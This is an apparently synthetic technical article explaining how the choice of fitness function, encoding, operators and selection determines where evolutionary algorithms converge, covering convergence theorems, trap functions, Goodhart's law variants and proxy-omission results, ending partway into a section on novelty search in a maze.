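# How the fitness objective determines what evolutionary algorithms converge to

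## Evolutionary algorithms and the role of the fitness function

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modeled on biological evolution. It keeps a population of candidate designs, makes altered copies of them, scores each one, and lets the better-scoring designs produce more of the next round's offspring. Engineers and researchers use it for wing sections, work schedules, robot controllers, antennas, and other problems where they can test a design but cannot calculate the best one directly. The score comes from a fitness function (often called an "objective"), a rule that someone writes before the search begins.

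The fitness function strongly influences where the search ends, because selection acts on the score it assigns. But a person also chooses how to describe a design to the algorithm, which changes to allow, where to begin and when to stop. Each of these choices can change where the search ends, even if the fitness function stays the same.

### The loop

*A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) describes an optimisation problem as a black box with a row of dials. Each combination of settings is a candidate solution, and the box outputs only a number for how good it is. The user usually has to supply only two problem-specific parts, the encoding and the rule that produces the number.

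The encoding represents a design as a string of bits or a list of numbers, for example, so that the algorithm can cut it up and alter it. A parameter with 1,200 legal values needs eleven bits, because ten bits give only 1,024 strings. Eleven bits give 2,048, so 848 strings correspond to no legal value. The user must decide whether to give those strings the worst possible score, leave them unscored, or make them duplicates of legal values.

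The algorithm scores an initial, typically random population and then selects parents from it. In the classic genetic algorithm, a candidate's expected number of copies is its score divided by the population's average score. Under one common scheme, a candidate that scores 1.36 times the average gets one copy for certain and a 36 per cent chance of a second. Other versions select parents by rank, or through small tournaments that pick the best of a few randomly drawn candidates.

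Recombination, or crossover, then cuts two parent strings at the same random point and swaps their tails. Mutation flips each bit with a low probability, typically below 1 per cent. Evolution strategies, which work on numerical parameters, instead add a small random amount to each one. The offspring replace all or part of the old population. Some versions always keep the best candidate found so far, a rule called elitism. The loop repeats until the scores stop improving or the time or money runs out.

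### Origins in Berlin and in Holland's work

Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and Peter Bienert, students in Berlin, wanted to reduce the drag of bodies in an air stream by experiment. On 12 June 1964 they tested the first evolution strategy in a wind tunnel, without a computer, on a plate of six flat strips joined by five adjustable hinges. The plate had 51⁵, or 345,025,251, possible shapes, according to *Evolutionary Computation Classics* (2006), a history of the episode. For mutation they threw playing chips with a plus on one face and a minus on the other. Two pluses moved a hinge one way, two minuses moved it the other way, and a mixed throw left it alone. They measured the drag and kept the new shape only if it was better. Schwefel later called this the (1+1) evolution strategy, for one parent and one offspring. He explains in the interview *Forty Five Years Of Evolution Strategies*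 (2009) that they had no population of objects to work with.

The experimenters chose a problem with an obvious answer, a flat plate, so that they could tell whether the method worked. Changing one hinge at a time, or following the measured slope, had left the plate in an S-shaped fold, but random changes got past it. Rechenberg (2000), in *Case studies in evolutionary experimentation and computation*, reports that the plate in the first run was practically flat after 300 generations, with no progress between generations 80 and 180. In the other runs, 200 generations were enough. Opponents had predicted that the method would take years or even millions of years. Schwefel says in the interview that they wrongly assumed mutations would be spread evenly over the whole space of shapes, when the chips kept each offspring close to its parent.

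Schwefel later used the same scheme in industry to shape a nozzle for a mixture of steam and water. According to TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES*, the goal was to maximize thrust, and he had to work by experiment because no simulation of such a nozzle existed.

Genetic algorithms come from John Holland, who published *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* in 1975. In *Genetic Algorithms Are NOT Function Optimizers*, De Jong stresses that Holland mainly wanted robust adaptive systems rather than a tool for finding the highest value of a function. Such systems must collect as much payoff as possible over a whole series of trials under uncertain conditions. Using many trials to search for a narrow peak that may not exist does little to serve that goal. De Jong grants that modified versions make powerful optimisers, but he warns against assuming that results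 about the original algorithm apply to them.

### One generation by hand

Take a wing with two design variables, meaning numbers that the search may change. One is the angle of attack *a*, the angle in degrees at which the wing meets the air, which may run from 0 to 12. The other is the camber *m*, the curvature of the section as a percentage of its length, which may run from 0 to 6. Suppose that

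lift = 0.1(*a* + *m*)

drag = 0.01 + 0.0005(*a*² + *m*²)

These are toy formulas that keep the arithmetic short. They leave out stall, the loss of lift at steep angles.

| Candidate | Angle *a* | Camber *m* | Lift | Drag | Lift ÷ drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.0140 | 28.6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.0225 | 31.1 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.0620 | 19.4 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 1.4 | 0.0600 | 23.3 |

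The two best scorers breed, and parents and children together form the next population. If the fitness function is lift alone, the parents are C and D. Swapping their cambers gives children at (10, 6) and (8, 2), and a mutation that adds 1 to the second child's camber makes it (8, 3). The children's lifts are 1.6 and 1.1. Average lift rises from 0.925 to 1.325, while average lift divided by drag falls from 25.6 to 21.7.

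The second run changes only the fitness function, scoring the same four candidates on lift divided by drag. A and B, which had no offspring in the first run, are now the parents. The same swap and mutation produce (2, 4) and (3, 3), with ratios of 30.0 and 31.6. The average ratio rises to 30.3, and average lift falls to 0.575.

The runs would diverge further in later generations. The ratio peaks where angle and camber are both about 3.16, and the child at (3, 3) is already almost there. Lift alone has no peak in these formulas. It keeps rising with angle and camber, so that search would end at whatever limits the user set, here 12 degrees and 6 per cent.

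### Goal, fitness function and selection

People use the word "objective" for the intended goal, the fitness function, and the selection that actually happens during a run. These three can differ from one another.

The intended goal is whatever the designer wants, and neither formula above contains it. A designer who wants a glider to travel as far as possible from a given height should score lift divided by drag, because in still air that ratio equals the distance covered per metre of height lost. If the aim is a low landing speed, there is a reason to score lift. Both runs worked correctly as searches, but the run on lift alone steadily made the population worse at gliding long distances.

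A fitness function can also mislead the search even when it gives the best design the highest score. Sipper, Urbanowicz and Moore (2018), in *To know the objective is not (necessarily) to know the objective function*, give the example of a robot that must get through a maze and whose controller is scored by how close to the exit the robot ends up. A controller that reaches the exit gets the highest score. But the robot starts near the exit, where its score is already high, and the search has to accept lower scores before it can find a controller that solves the maze. They suggest that a better function might include other quantities, such as the number of times the robot hits a wall.

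Doncieux (2014) calls a term added to the fitness function a goal refiner if it changes the optimum, and a process helper if it only makes the search more efficient. A heavy enough penalty for hitting walls changes the optimum, even though it might look like a process helper, because the best-scoring robot is then one that stands still.

Which candidates reproduce depends on the selection procedure as well as the fitness function. *Beyond black-box optimization*, a review by Doncieux and Jean-Baptiste Mouret, explains that in the usual view of evolutionary robotics, the two together create selective pressure. In the wing example, if only the top two breed, C and D leave no offspring under lift divided by drag. If the chance of breeding is proportional to the score, C and D get about 42 per cent of the draws from the same scores. De Jong notes that late in a run, once most scores lie between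 99 and 100, proportional selection hardly distinguishes 99.988 from 100. Selecting by rank restores the pressure without changing which candidates count as better.

The precision of the fitness measurement also affects what an evolutionary algorithm converges to. In the Berlin experiment, the goal was to minimize drag, and the score was a drag reading. The plate stayed slightly bent because the readings could not distinguish a flat plate from a nearly flat one, so selection could not favor the flatter shape.

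### Landscapes and convergence

A fitness landscape is the usual way to picture this. It is a map of all possible candidates in which the height of each point is its score. Stadler and Stephens trace the idea to theoretical biology in *Landscapes and Effective Fitness*. The highest point is the global optimum. A local optimum is higher than every point near it, but there may be a higher point elsewhere. The S-shaped fold in the wind tunnel was a local optimum.

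In a fitness landscape, the fitness function sets the height of each point, but the variation operators, the rules for mutation and recombination, determine which points are neighbours. Two candidates are neighbours if one change turns the first into the second, and the operators define which changes are possible. Jones (1995) therefore argues for a "one-operator, one-landscape" view, in which crossover and mutation each have their own landscape.

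An evolutionary algorithm converges when its population, or the best candidate found, settles on a solution or set of solutions. The solution may be poor, and the convergence may be incomplete. When De Jong ran a genetic algorithm to maximize *x*² between 0 and 4, the population moved quickly toward the optimum at 4, but after several hundred generations mutation and crossover were still adding variety as fast as selection removed it. On landscapes with several peaks, the population usually gathers on one high peak, often but not always the highest. Without elitism, the algorithm can lose the best candidate after finding it.

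### What else can decide the result

Even in very simple cases, what an evolutionary algorithm converges to can depend on the encoding, the variation operators, the starting population and the computational budget, as well as the fitness function.

The encoding limits which designs the search can reach. Schwefel assembled his nozzles from conical pieces 10 mm long, with an entrance of 32 mm and a narrowest diameter of 6 mm, so the search could not produce a nozzle outside that family, whatever thrust he measured. Encoding also affects which reachable designs are easy to find. In ordinary binary, 0111111 and 1000000 are consecutive numbers but differ in all seven bits. De Jong describes a population that settles on strings beginning 1000 although the optimum, 0111111, is only one step away in value. He calls this barrier a Hamming cliff. Other codes avoid this problem, but a user who doesn't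 know the function can always pick a poor one.

For the variation operators the clearest early evidence is Schwefel's diploma thesis of 1965, which *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* summarises. He analysed a search in which each variable moves by a fixed step up, a fixed step down, or not at all, with equal probability. On a curved ridge such a search could stop for good at a point that was not even a local optimum. A small function of the same type shows how:

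*f* = *x* + *y* − 10(*x* − 2*y*)²

The function *f* has a ridge that rises without limit along the line *x* = 2*y*. At (0, 0), *f* = 0. With steps of size 1, the best of the eight neighbouring points is (1, 1), which scores −8, so the search stays at (0, 0). With the same fitness function but steps of 0.1, it can move to (0.1, 0.1), which scores 0.1, and continue up the ridge. Schwefel concluded that step sizes should vary continuously, and evolution strategies adopted Gaussian mutation.

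Rechenberg's more general condition is that the fitness function must show what he calls strong causality, at least piecewise. This roughly means that small changes in a design make small changes in its score. Without some order of this kind, selection among neighbouring designs gives no guide to where better ones lie.

The starting population matters most when variation is weak. De Jong notes that selection with no mutation or crossover soon fills the population with copies of the best member of the first generation. The fitness function then determines only which of the starting designs takes over. In the wing example, the population becomes four copies of D if fitness is lift, and four copies of B if fitness is lift divided by drag.

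Whitley calculates that if one evaluation takes an hour, 10,000 evaluations take more than a year and cover only about 50 generations of a population of 200. A proof that the search must eventually reach the optimum is of little practical use when evaluations are this slow. De Jong makes the same point about mutation, which can in principle produce any string. Once a population has drifted to the wrong region, the chance of hitting the optimum may fall below one in ten billion.

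Very different kinds of evidence bear on how these influences weigh against each other. Convergence proofs are exact, but they rest on assumptions that real runs may not meet. Experiments that change only the fitness function isolate its effect most directly, but they usually use small problems. Natural selection offers a comparison with a process that has no written score. Work on aerofoils, burners and antennas shows what happens when a score comes from a computationally demanding simulation or a physical test, although successes may be overrepresented in published cases. Researchers' first-hand accounts of exploits, in which candidates score well without meeting the intended goal, establish that exploits happen but give little evidence of how often. Other tests use scores from trained models or opponents, and these scores can be wrong in ways that no one wrote down. In the newest systems,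 a language model writes the variations, so the variation operator brings much prior knowledge to the search.

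## What the mathematics says about where selection leads

Convergence theorems describe what a search does given unlimited time. For algorithms that never discard their best candidate, these theorems show that the best candidate eventually reaches the highest available score wherever the population started, so the fitness function alone determines the outcome. Real searches stop, so their results also depend on the encoding and the variation operators, which sometimes change the time needed by factors too large for any computing budget. The mathematics also shows that some algorithms optimize a different function from the one their author wrote, and it gives conditions under which a higher score no longer indicates a better design.

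### Convergence in the limit

Rudolph (1994), in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, studied the classic genetic algorithm with proportional selection, crossover and bit-flip mutation, which doesn't automatically keep the best candidate. He defined convergence to the global optimum to mean that the probability of the current population containing an optimal string tends to 1. He proved that the algorithm never converges in this sense, whatever the starting population, crossover operator or fitness function, as long as scores are positive and not all equal.

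The proof treats the whole population as one state of a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. Mutation flips each bit independently with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so it can turn any population into any other in one generation. This remains possible with crossover, and selection always has some chance of leaving the mutated population unchanged. Every population therefore has a positive long-run probability, including those that contain no optimal string, so the algorithm loses the optimum and finds it again infinitely often.

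In one small example, the candidates are single bits, where 0 scores 1 and 1 scores 2, and the population has two members and a mutation rate of 0.1. In the long run, the population is two 1s in 65 per cent of generations, one of each in 11 per cent, and two 0s in 23 per cent. The better candidate is therefore missing almost a quarter of the time, even though there are only two candidates. Selection still raises the long-run share of 1s from a half to 71 per cent.

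Rudolph then added one extra slot to the population to store the best string found so far. Once the slot holds an optimal string, nothing can remove it, and the algorithm has some chance of finding one from any other state, so the probability that the slot holds one tends to 1. He attributes convergence to the "algorithmic trick of keeping track of the best solution found over time". In his proof, the stored string does not breed. If it does, as is usual under elitism, the search behaves differently, and he notes that this may help on some problems and hurt on others.

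Rudolph's later paper, *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* (1996), extends the result to any kind of candidate under two conditions. Selection must never lose the best candidate, and from every population, variation must have at least a fixed probability δ > 0 of producing a candidate whose fitness is within a chosen tolerance of the optimum. The chance of finding such a candidate within *t* generations is then at least 1 − (1 − δ)^*t*. Ordinary bit-flipping meets the condition on variation because it can turn any string into any other.

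Neither condition concerns the shape of the fitness function. The theorem covers smooth functions, jagged ones and functions that reward the wrong thing. In each case the algorithm converges to the candidate with the highest score, whether or not it meets the intended goal.

Many evolution strategies change their step size during a run, which can violate the condition on variation. In *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy to a Critical Point*, Glasmachers analysed a version with one parent and one offspring that lengthens its steps after a success and shortens them after a failure. It never loses its best candidate. On a smooth function whose better regions are bounded, it gets arbitrarily close to critical points, where the slope is zero, but such a point may not be the global optimum.

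The search can also stop too early. One of Glasmachers's examples is minimising *x*³ + *y*². At (0, 0) the slope is zero, but any move straight towards negative *x* is an improvement. The improving region narrows to a cusp at the origin, so shorter steps are less likely to land inside it, and each failure shortens the steps further. Making the initial step small enough brings the probability that the search stays at the origin forever as close to 1 as one likes. Schwefel's ridge stopped a search with fixed steps in a similar way.

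### A trap for any realistic budget

The trap function is a standard example of how long the limit can take. It scores a string of *n* bits by counting its ones. A string of all ones scores *n*, the maximum. Every other string scores *n* − 1 minus its number of ones. For *n* = 4:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Unless a string is one flip from the optimum, flipping one bit raises its score only if it turns a one into a zero. A search that keeps its best candidate soon arrives at all zeros. Every other string except the optimum scores lower than all zeros, so a search with one parent and one offspring can leave only by flipping all *n* bits at once.

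At a mutation rate of 1/*n*, the chance of flipping all *n* bits at once is (1/*n*)^*n* per trial. For *n* = 4, this is 1/256, and a thousand trials have about a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. For *n* = 20, the chance per trial is about 10⁻²⁶. A computer that tested a million offspring a second would need about three trillion years on average, although it could check all 1,048,576 strings in just over a second. Rudolph's theorem holds in both cases. Rudolph himself says that the guarantee is of no practical interest, because anyone can enumerate a finite set of candidates in finite time, and that the useful question is how long the algorithm takes.

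Researchers call functions like this deceptive, because following better scores leads away from the best one. The maze robot that starts near the exit faces the same problem. Crossover does not obviously help with the trap either, because each bit, judged by itself, scores better on average as a 0. Over all sixteen four-bit strings, those that begin with 0 average 1.5 and those that begin with 1 average 1.125, and the same holds for every other position.

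The trap depends on the operators as well as the fitness function. With twenty bits, raising the mutation rate to 1/2 improves the odds of jumping from all zeros to all ones to about one in a million, but each offspring is then a random string that inherits nothing from its parent. With the same fitness function, an operator that sometimes inverts the whole string would make the problem trivial, because it could make that jump in one move.

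Changing the fitness function can help just as much. A plain count of ones has the same optimum as the trap function, and a search can reach it from any starting point by improving one bit at a time. But someone who knows enough to write that function usually already knows the optimum.

### What no free lunch does and does not imply

No search method escapes traps in general. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem: averaged over all possible fitness functions on a finite set of candidates, all methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well after any given number of tests.

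An example with three candidates shows why. If each scores either 0 or 1, there are eight possible fitness functions. Any method that tests two different candidates will find only 0s on two of the eight functions, whether it always tests the first two or uses the first result to choose the second. When all eight functions count equally, the scores seen so far give no information about an untested candidate.

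A method that does badly on one function does correspondingly better on others. For example, if the all-zero and all-one strings in the trap function swap scores, the climb towards zeros ends at the optimum. A typical run then needs at most a few hundred trials, instead of trillions of years.

Evolutionary algorithms can do better than random guessing on real problems without contradicting the theorem. On almost all of the functions in the theorem's average, the scores of neighbouring candidates are unrelated, so these functions lack what Rechenberg called strong causality. Engineering problems are not a random sample of these functions. A wing with slightly more camber usually has slightly different lift, and a method that makes small changes can use this.

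The choice of fitness function still matters under the theorem, which compares search methods over given collections of functions. An average over algorithms can't show whether the highest-scoring wing is the one the designer wanted. If anything, the theorem is a reason to look closely at how well the score matches the changes the algorithm can make, since any advantage over blind search has to come from that match.

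### Order, gaps and level

Selection procedures differ in what information they use from a score. If two candidates score 1 and 2, proportional selection picks the better one with probability 2/3. Adding 100 to both scores preserves their difference and order, but the better candidate's chance falls to 102/203, or 50.2 per cent. Squaring the original scores instead raises that chance to 80 per cent.

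These differences compound over generations. In a large population, if we ignore mutation and chance, proportional selection multiplies the ratio of better to worse candidates by the ratio of their scores each generation. If one candidate in 1,000 is of the better type and the scores are 1 and 2, the better type makes up half the population after about ten generations. With scores of 101 and 102, it takes about 700. In a small population, random losses could easily eliminate the better type before then.

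Selection by rank depends only on the order of the scores. If the algorithm draws two candidates and keeps the better one, the better type therefore takes about ten generations under either scoring. Glasmachers proves his results for rank-based algorithms that keep their best candidate. He cannot measure their progress by gains in score, because rescaling the scores without changing their order could make any gain arbitrarily large or small. He instead measures the volume of the region that contains better candidates, which stays the same under any such rescaling.

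A rank-based algorithm uses the fitness function only to order candidates from worst to best. Replacing lift with its square or logarithm therefore doesn't affect the search, provided lift is positive, because the order stays the same. But rescaling one term of a sum can change the order. If fitness is lift minus drag, doubling the weight on drag can reverse the ranking of two wings, and the search may then end at a different design.

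### The objective an evolution strategy climbs

Many modern evolution strategies keep a single centre, a list of parameter values, instead of a set of surviving candidates. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes one such strategy. In each generation, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the centre to make many offspring, scores them, and moves the centre in the direction of the noise that went with high scores.

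Let μ be the centre, *s* the standard deviation of the noise and ε a standard normal random number. The average score of the offspring is

*J*(μ) = E[*f*(μ + *s*ε)] = ∫ *f*(*x*) *p*(*x* − μ) d*x*

where *p* is the normal density with standard deviation *s*. The centre μ appears only in the density. Differentiating the density with respect to μ multiplies it by (*x* − μ)/*s*², which equals ε/*s*, so

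*J*′(μ) = (1/*s*) E[*f*(μ + *s*ε) ε]

The algorithm can estimate the right-hand side by multiplying each offspring's score by its noise and averaging the results. A step in that direction goes uphill on *J*. The method never differentiates *f*, so it works even if *f* has jumps, as *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) write the same objective for evolution strategies that adjust the weights of language models.

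So this kind of algorithm climbs *J*, the fitness function averaged over a neighbourhood, and the highest point of *J* can be far from the highest point of *f*. Take a Gaussian peak of height *h* and width *w*:

*f*(*x*) = *h* exp(−*x*²/2*w*²)

With the centre on top of the peak, the average multiplies this curve by the density of the noise. The product of two Gaussians is another Gaussian, and integrating it gives

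*J*(0) = *hw*/√(*w*² + *s*²)

Suppose that the landscape has two such peaks, far enough apart not to overlap, and that the noise *s* is 0.5. Offspring of a centre on a peak of height 10 and width 0.1 have an average fitness of 1.96. For a peak of height 8 and width 2, the average is 7.76. The algorithm favours the lower peak because most offspring of a centre on the tall peak land off to its sides. It favours the tall peak only if *s* is below about 0.075.

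More parameters make the effect much stronger, because the factor *w*/√(*w*² + *s*²) applies once for each parameter. With ten parameters and round peaks of the same heights and widths, the broad peak is worth about 5.9 and the narrow one less than a millionth.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) provides some experimental support for this. It compares networks trained to control a simulated walking humanoid. Those trained with an evolution strategy were significantly more robust to random changes in their parameters than those trained with a gradient-based method. This is what one would expect if the evolution strategy favours parameters whose whole neighbourhood scores well, though the two training methods also differ considerably in other ways.

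Whether the smoothing is a fault depends on the goal. If a workshop can only cut a part to within half a millimetre, a design that works only when cut to within a tenth of a millimetre is useless, and the average over the neighbourhood is closer to the goal than the written score. If someone wants the single best set of numbers and will use it exactly, the smoothing gives the wrong answer.

The result also depends on details of the algorithm. Hayes and colleagues note that implementations usually normalise the scores within each generation, either by rank or by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. The second method leaves the expected uphill direction roughly unchanged. Ranking changes the quantity that the algorithm averages, so the figures for the two peaks no longer apply exactly. An algorithm that shrinks *s* during the run gradually brings *J* closer to *f*, but by then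 it may already be on the broad peak. The (1+1) strategy, which compares one offspring with its parent, does not climb *J*, and if it lands near the top of the tall peak, it stays there.

### When the score contains an error

Up to here the fitness function has been the standard of success. Suppose now that it only approximates the goal:

score = quality + error

The error is fixed for each candidate, as when a flaw in a simulation gives certain shapes scores that are too high. Testing the same candidate repeatedly and averaging the scores would remove random measurement noise, but not this error.

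If quality and error are independent and each has a standard normal distribution, drawing candidates at random and keeping the one with the highest score gives the following expected results.

| Candidates tested | Score of the winner | Quality of the winner | Quality if selected on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

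The winner's score is on average half quality and half luck, because the two vary equally and selection acts only on their sum. The winner among a million candidates is better than the winner among a thousand, but its quality falls further short of both its own score and the quality of the best candidate available.

*Embedded Agency*, a 2019 survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, treats this kind of disappointment as the easiest to correct, by Bayesian reasoning. Here the correction is to halve every score. That gives a forecast of the winner's quality that is right on average, but it leaves the order unchanged, so the same candidate wins. The correction improves the choice only if some scores are known to be less reliable than others, because it then marks those down more.

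The correlation between score and goal among the top scorers depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and discrepancy. With normal errors, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. With errors that follow a power law, and so produce extreme values far more often than the goal does, the correlation turns negative, so that beyond some point a higher score indicates a worse candidate.

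A theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) assumes that quality and error are independent, that quality has a finite average, that the error is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. Under these assumptions, as the required score rises without limit, the expected quality of the candidates that reach it approaches the average quality of the whole population.

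For example, suppose quality is still standard normal and the chance that the error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1. Nearly every candidate that scores 100 then has an enormous error and an ordinary quality, because one error in 10,000 exceeds 100, whereas a normal variable practically never reaches even 50. Candidates that score above a high threshold *t* have an average quality of about 2/*t*, which is 0.2 at a threshold of 10 and 0.02 at 100.

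Selecting by rank does not prevent this. The individual with the absurdly high score still ranks first, but it spreads through the population more slowly than it would under proportional selection.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. This ordering assumes that goal and error are independent, which may well be untrue of real fitness functions. For example, a flaw in a simulator could easily favour bad designs in particular. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and works through cases in which goal and error depend on each other. In one of them, the goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value, as optimisation proceeds. In that case, when the error's tail was lighter,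 large errors went with even lower values of the goal, which is roughly the opposite of the pattern under independence. A designer therefore needs to know how the errors relate to quality as well as how large they can get.

The results above describe one round of selection from independent candidates. An evolutionary algorithm repeats the selection and makes new candidates similar to the previous winners. When similar designs share scoring errors, offspring tend to inherit the errors that inflated their parents' scores, so the independent draws in the table probably understate how fast errors can accumulate.

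### Four ways for a proxy to fail

People usually call these effects Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people try to use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish at least four mechanisms behind it, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines each.

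The table above shows regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that recruits on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. For example, the wing formulas in the previous section leave out stall. This matters little at small angles, but a search for the highest lift goes to the steepest permitted angle, where the formulas are least reliable. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the behaviour can change sharply once optimisation moves past the typical cases.

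In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure does not change the goal. For example, robots that navigate a maze well seldom hit walls, but a robot can also avoid walls by standing still, in which case it never leaves the maze.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with different aims who games the measure, and an ordinary evolutionary run with a fixed fitness function has no such agent. The results can still look as if an opponent had gamed the score, because a search through very many candidates will find a flaw in the score if exploiting it raises fitness enough and the variation operators can reach it. The other Goodhart mechanisms are enough to explain this.

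### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

Designers often omit part of the goal because they cannot measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the best-known mathematical treatment of this problem. It describes the world by *L* attributes, all of which a person values. Resources are limited, so no one can raise every attribute at once. The person gives an optimiser a score that depends on fewer than *L* attributes and rises with each attribute it includes. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

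Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute in the score, and score higher, so the search could not have settled there. The lift-only wing ends in much the same way, with the highest drag that the limits allow.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is their sum, and the squares of the four may not add up to more than 100. Suppose that the score counts only revenue and engagement, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 1 for each of those two and 7 for each of the others. If the optimiser trades them off evenly along the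 resource limit, it passes through these points:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early in the run, the true value rises with the score, so anyone who checked would be satisfied. The true value peaks when all four attributes are equal, then falls below its starting point as the score keeps rising.

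Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the harm from any such omission has no limit. For any given value, the set of states that meet the resource limit and have at least that value must be compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any score that leaves out an attribute eventually pushes the true value below any given level. The result applies to any optimization method, including evolutionary algorithms, but only if the method reaches the maximum score. A search that stops early or gets stuck on a lower peak may never cause the damage.

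In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the compactness condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not guarantee a loss when the floors are high. In his example, two attributes *x* and *y* have floors of zero, the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and the true value is *x* + *y*. Maximising *x* alone ends at a value of about 4.25, which is a loss from a start at (3, 3), where the value is 6, but a gain from a start at (2, 2), where it is 4. The final value is well below the best possible value of about 6.64 in both cases.

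The compactness condition is too strong because it fails for every measure of value that has a lower limit, even though maximising *x* alone still pushes the search into the same corner. These objections seem right, but they mainly narrow the theorem's scope. The result that omitted attributes end at their floors still stands. How much harm this does depends on where the floors are and where the search began, which a designer can sometimes find out.

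The model allows two remedies. One is to forbid any change to the omitted attributes, although this is difficult when nobody has listed them. The other is to let the person rewrite the score during the run, so that at each stage it includes the attributes where an extra unit of resources adds the most value. At the start of the recommendation example, a small amount of resources put into revenue adds seven times as much value as the same amount put into diversity. Once all four attributes reach 5, the returns are equal, and a score with only two of the four can no longer increase value. This method is guaranteed to work only if the steps between revisions are small and the optimiser does not waste resources. Many engineers already do something like this informally when they dislike the result of a run and change the fitness function before the next one.

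### Complete scores with the wrong weights

A score that rises with every attribute a person values can still lead to a bad result if it trades those attributes off differently than the person does. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to such scores. They always lead to the Pareto front, the set of states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse, but they may lead to any part of it. The paper proves that when the possible states are bounded, some score of this type brings the true value down to a given level if and only if the front contains a point that bad.

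How much wrong weights matter depends on the shape of the limits. Suppose the true value is 2*a* + *b* but the score is *a* + 2*b*. If *a* and *b* cannot be negative and their sum may not exceed 10, the score is highest when *a* is 0 and *b* is 10, which gives a true value of 10 out of a possible 20, a loss of half. If instead *a*² + *b*² may not exceed 100, the front is curved and the score is highest at a mix of *a* and *b*, which gives a true value of 17.9 out of a possible 22.4, a loss of a fifth.

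Cross and colleagues also consider scores that are right almost everywhere. In one example, a program sets two switches at a railway junction, giving four possible states. The score matches the human values for three of them but is highest for the state in which two trains collide, so an optimiser that finds the highest score causes the collision. For continuous problems, they prove that one can always add a spike to an accurate score at the worst possible state, thin enough to pass any test of average accuracy. An optimiser that finds the highest score will then choose that state.

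These proofs show that bad scores exist, but as the paper acknowledges, they give no probability that a designer will write one, and the spike in the proof is an unnatural construction. For the spike to mislead an evolutionary algorithm, the search must also find it and stay on it. An algorithm that keeps its best candidate needs to land on the spike only once. An evolution strategy with fixed noise would hardly react to it, because by the formula for Gaussian peaks, a spike of height 1 and width 0.001 has a smoothed height of only 0.002 when *s* = 0.5. Smoothing hides a narrow false optimum just as it hides a narrow genuine one, but it does little against a flaw that raises the score over a wide region.

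## Experiments that change only the objective

The trap function is a theoretical example of how following a score can lead away from the goal. To test this idea on actual searches, experimenters change the reward, meaning the criterion that decides which candidates reproduce, and keep the task and as much of the algorithm as possible fixed. They run each version dozens of times with different random numbers. If the versions produce different results, the reward is the likely cause, provided nothing else changed with it. In the clearest case, a robot maze, a new reward raised the success rate from 3 runs in 40 to 39 in 40. But much of that gain depended on how the experimenters chose to describe a robot's behaviour, and several other well-known experiments changed more than the reward.

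### Closeness or novelty in a maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that indicate the direction of the goal. The search algorithm was NEAT, which starts with very small networks and adds nodes and connections over generations.

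In one version, the score was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. Both of Lehman and Stanley's mazes contain dead ends that run close to the goal, so this score can mislead the search, as in Sipper and colleagues' maze example. In the harder maze, the successful route first passes through areas with much lower scores.

The other version, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards robots for doing something new. The designer first chooses a description of behaviour, here the point where the robot ends up. The novelty of a robot *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar robots in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were novel in their time:

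ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ), for *i* = 1 to *k*

Here μᵢ is the *i*th nearest neighbour, and in the mazes dist is the squared straight-line distance between end points.

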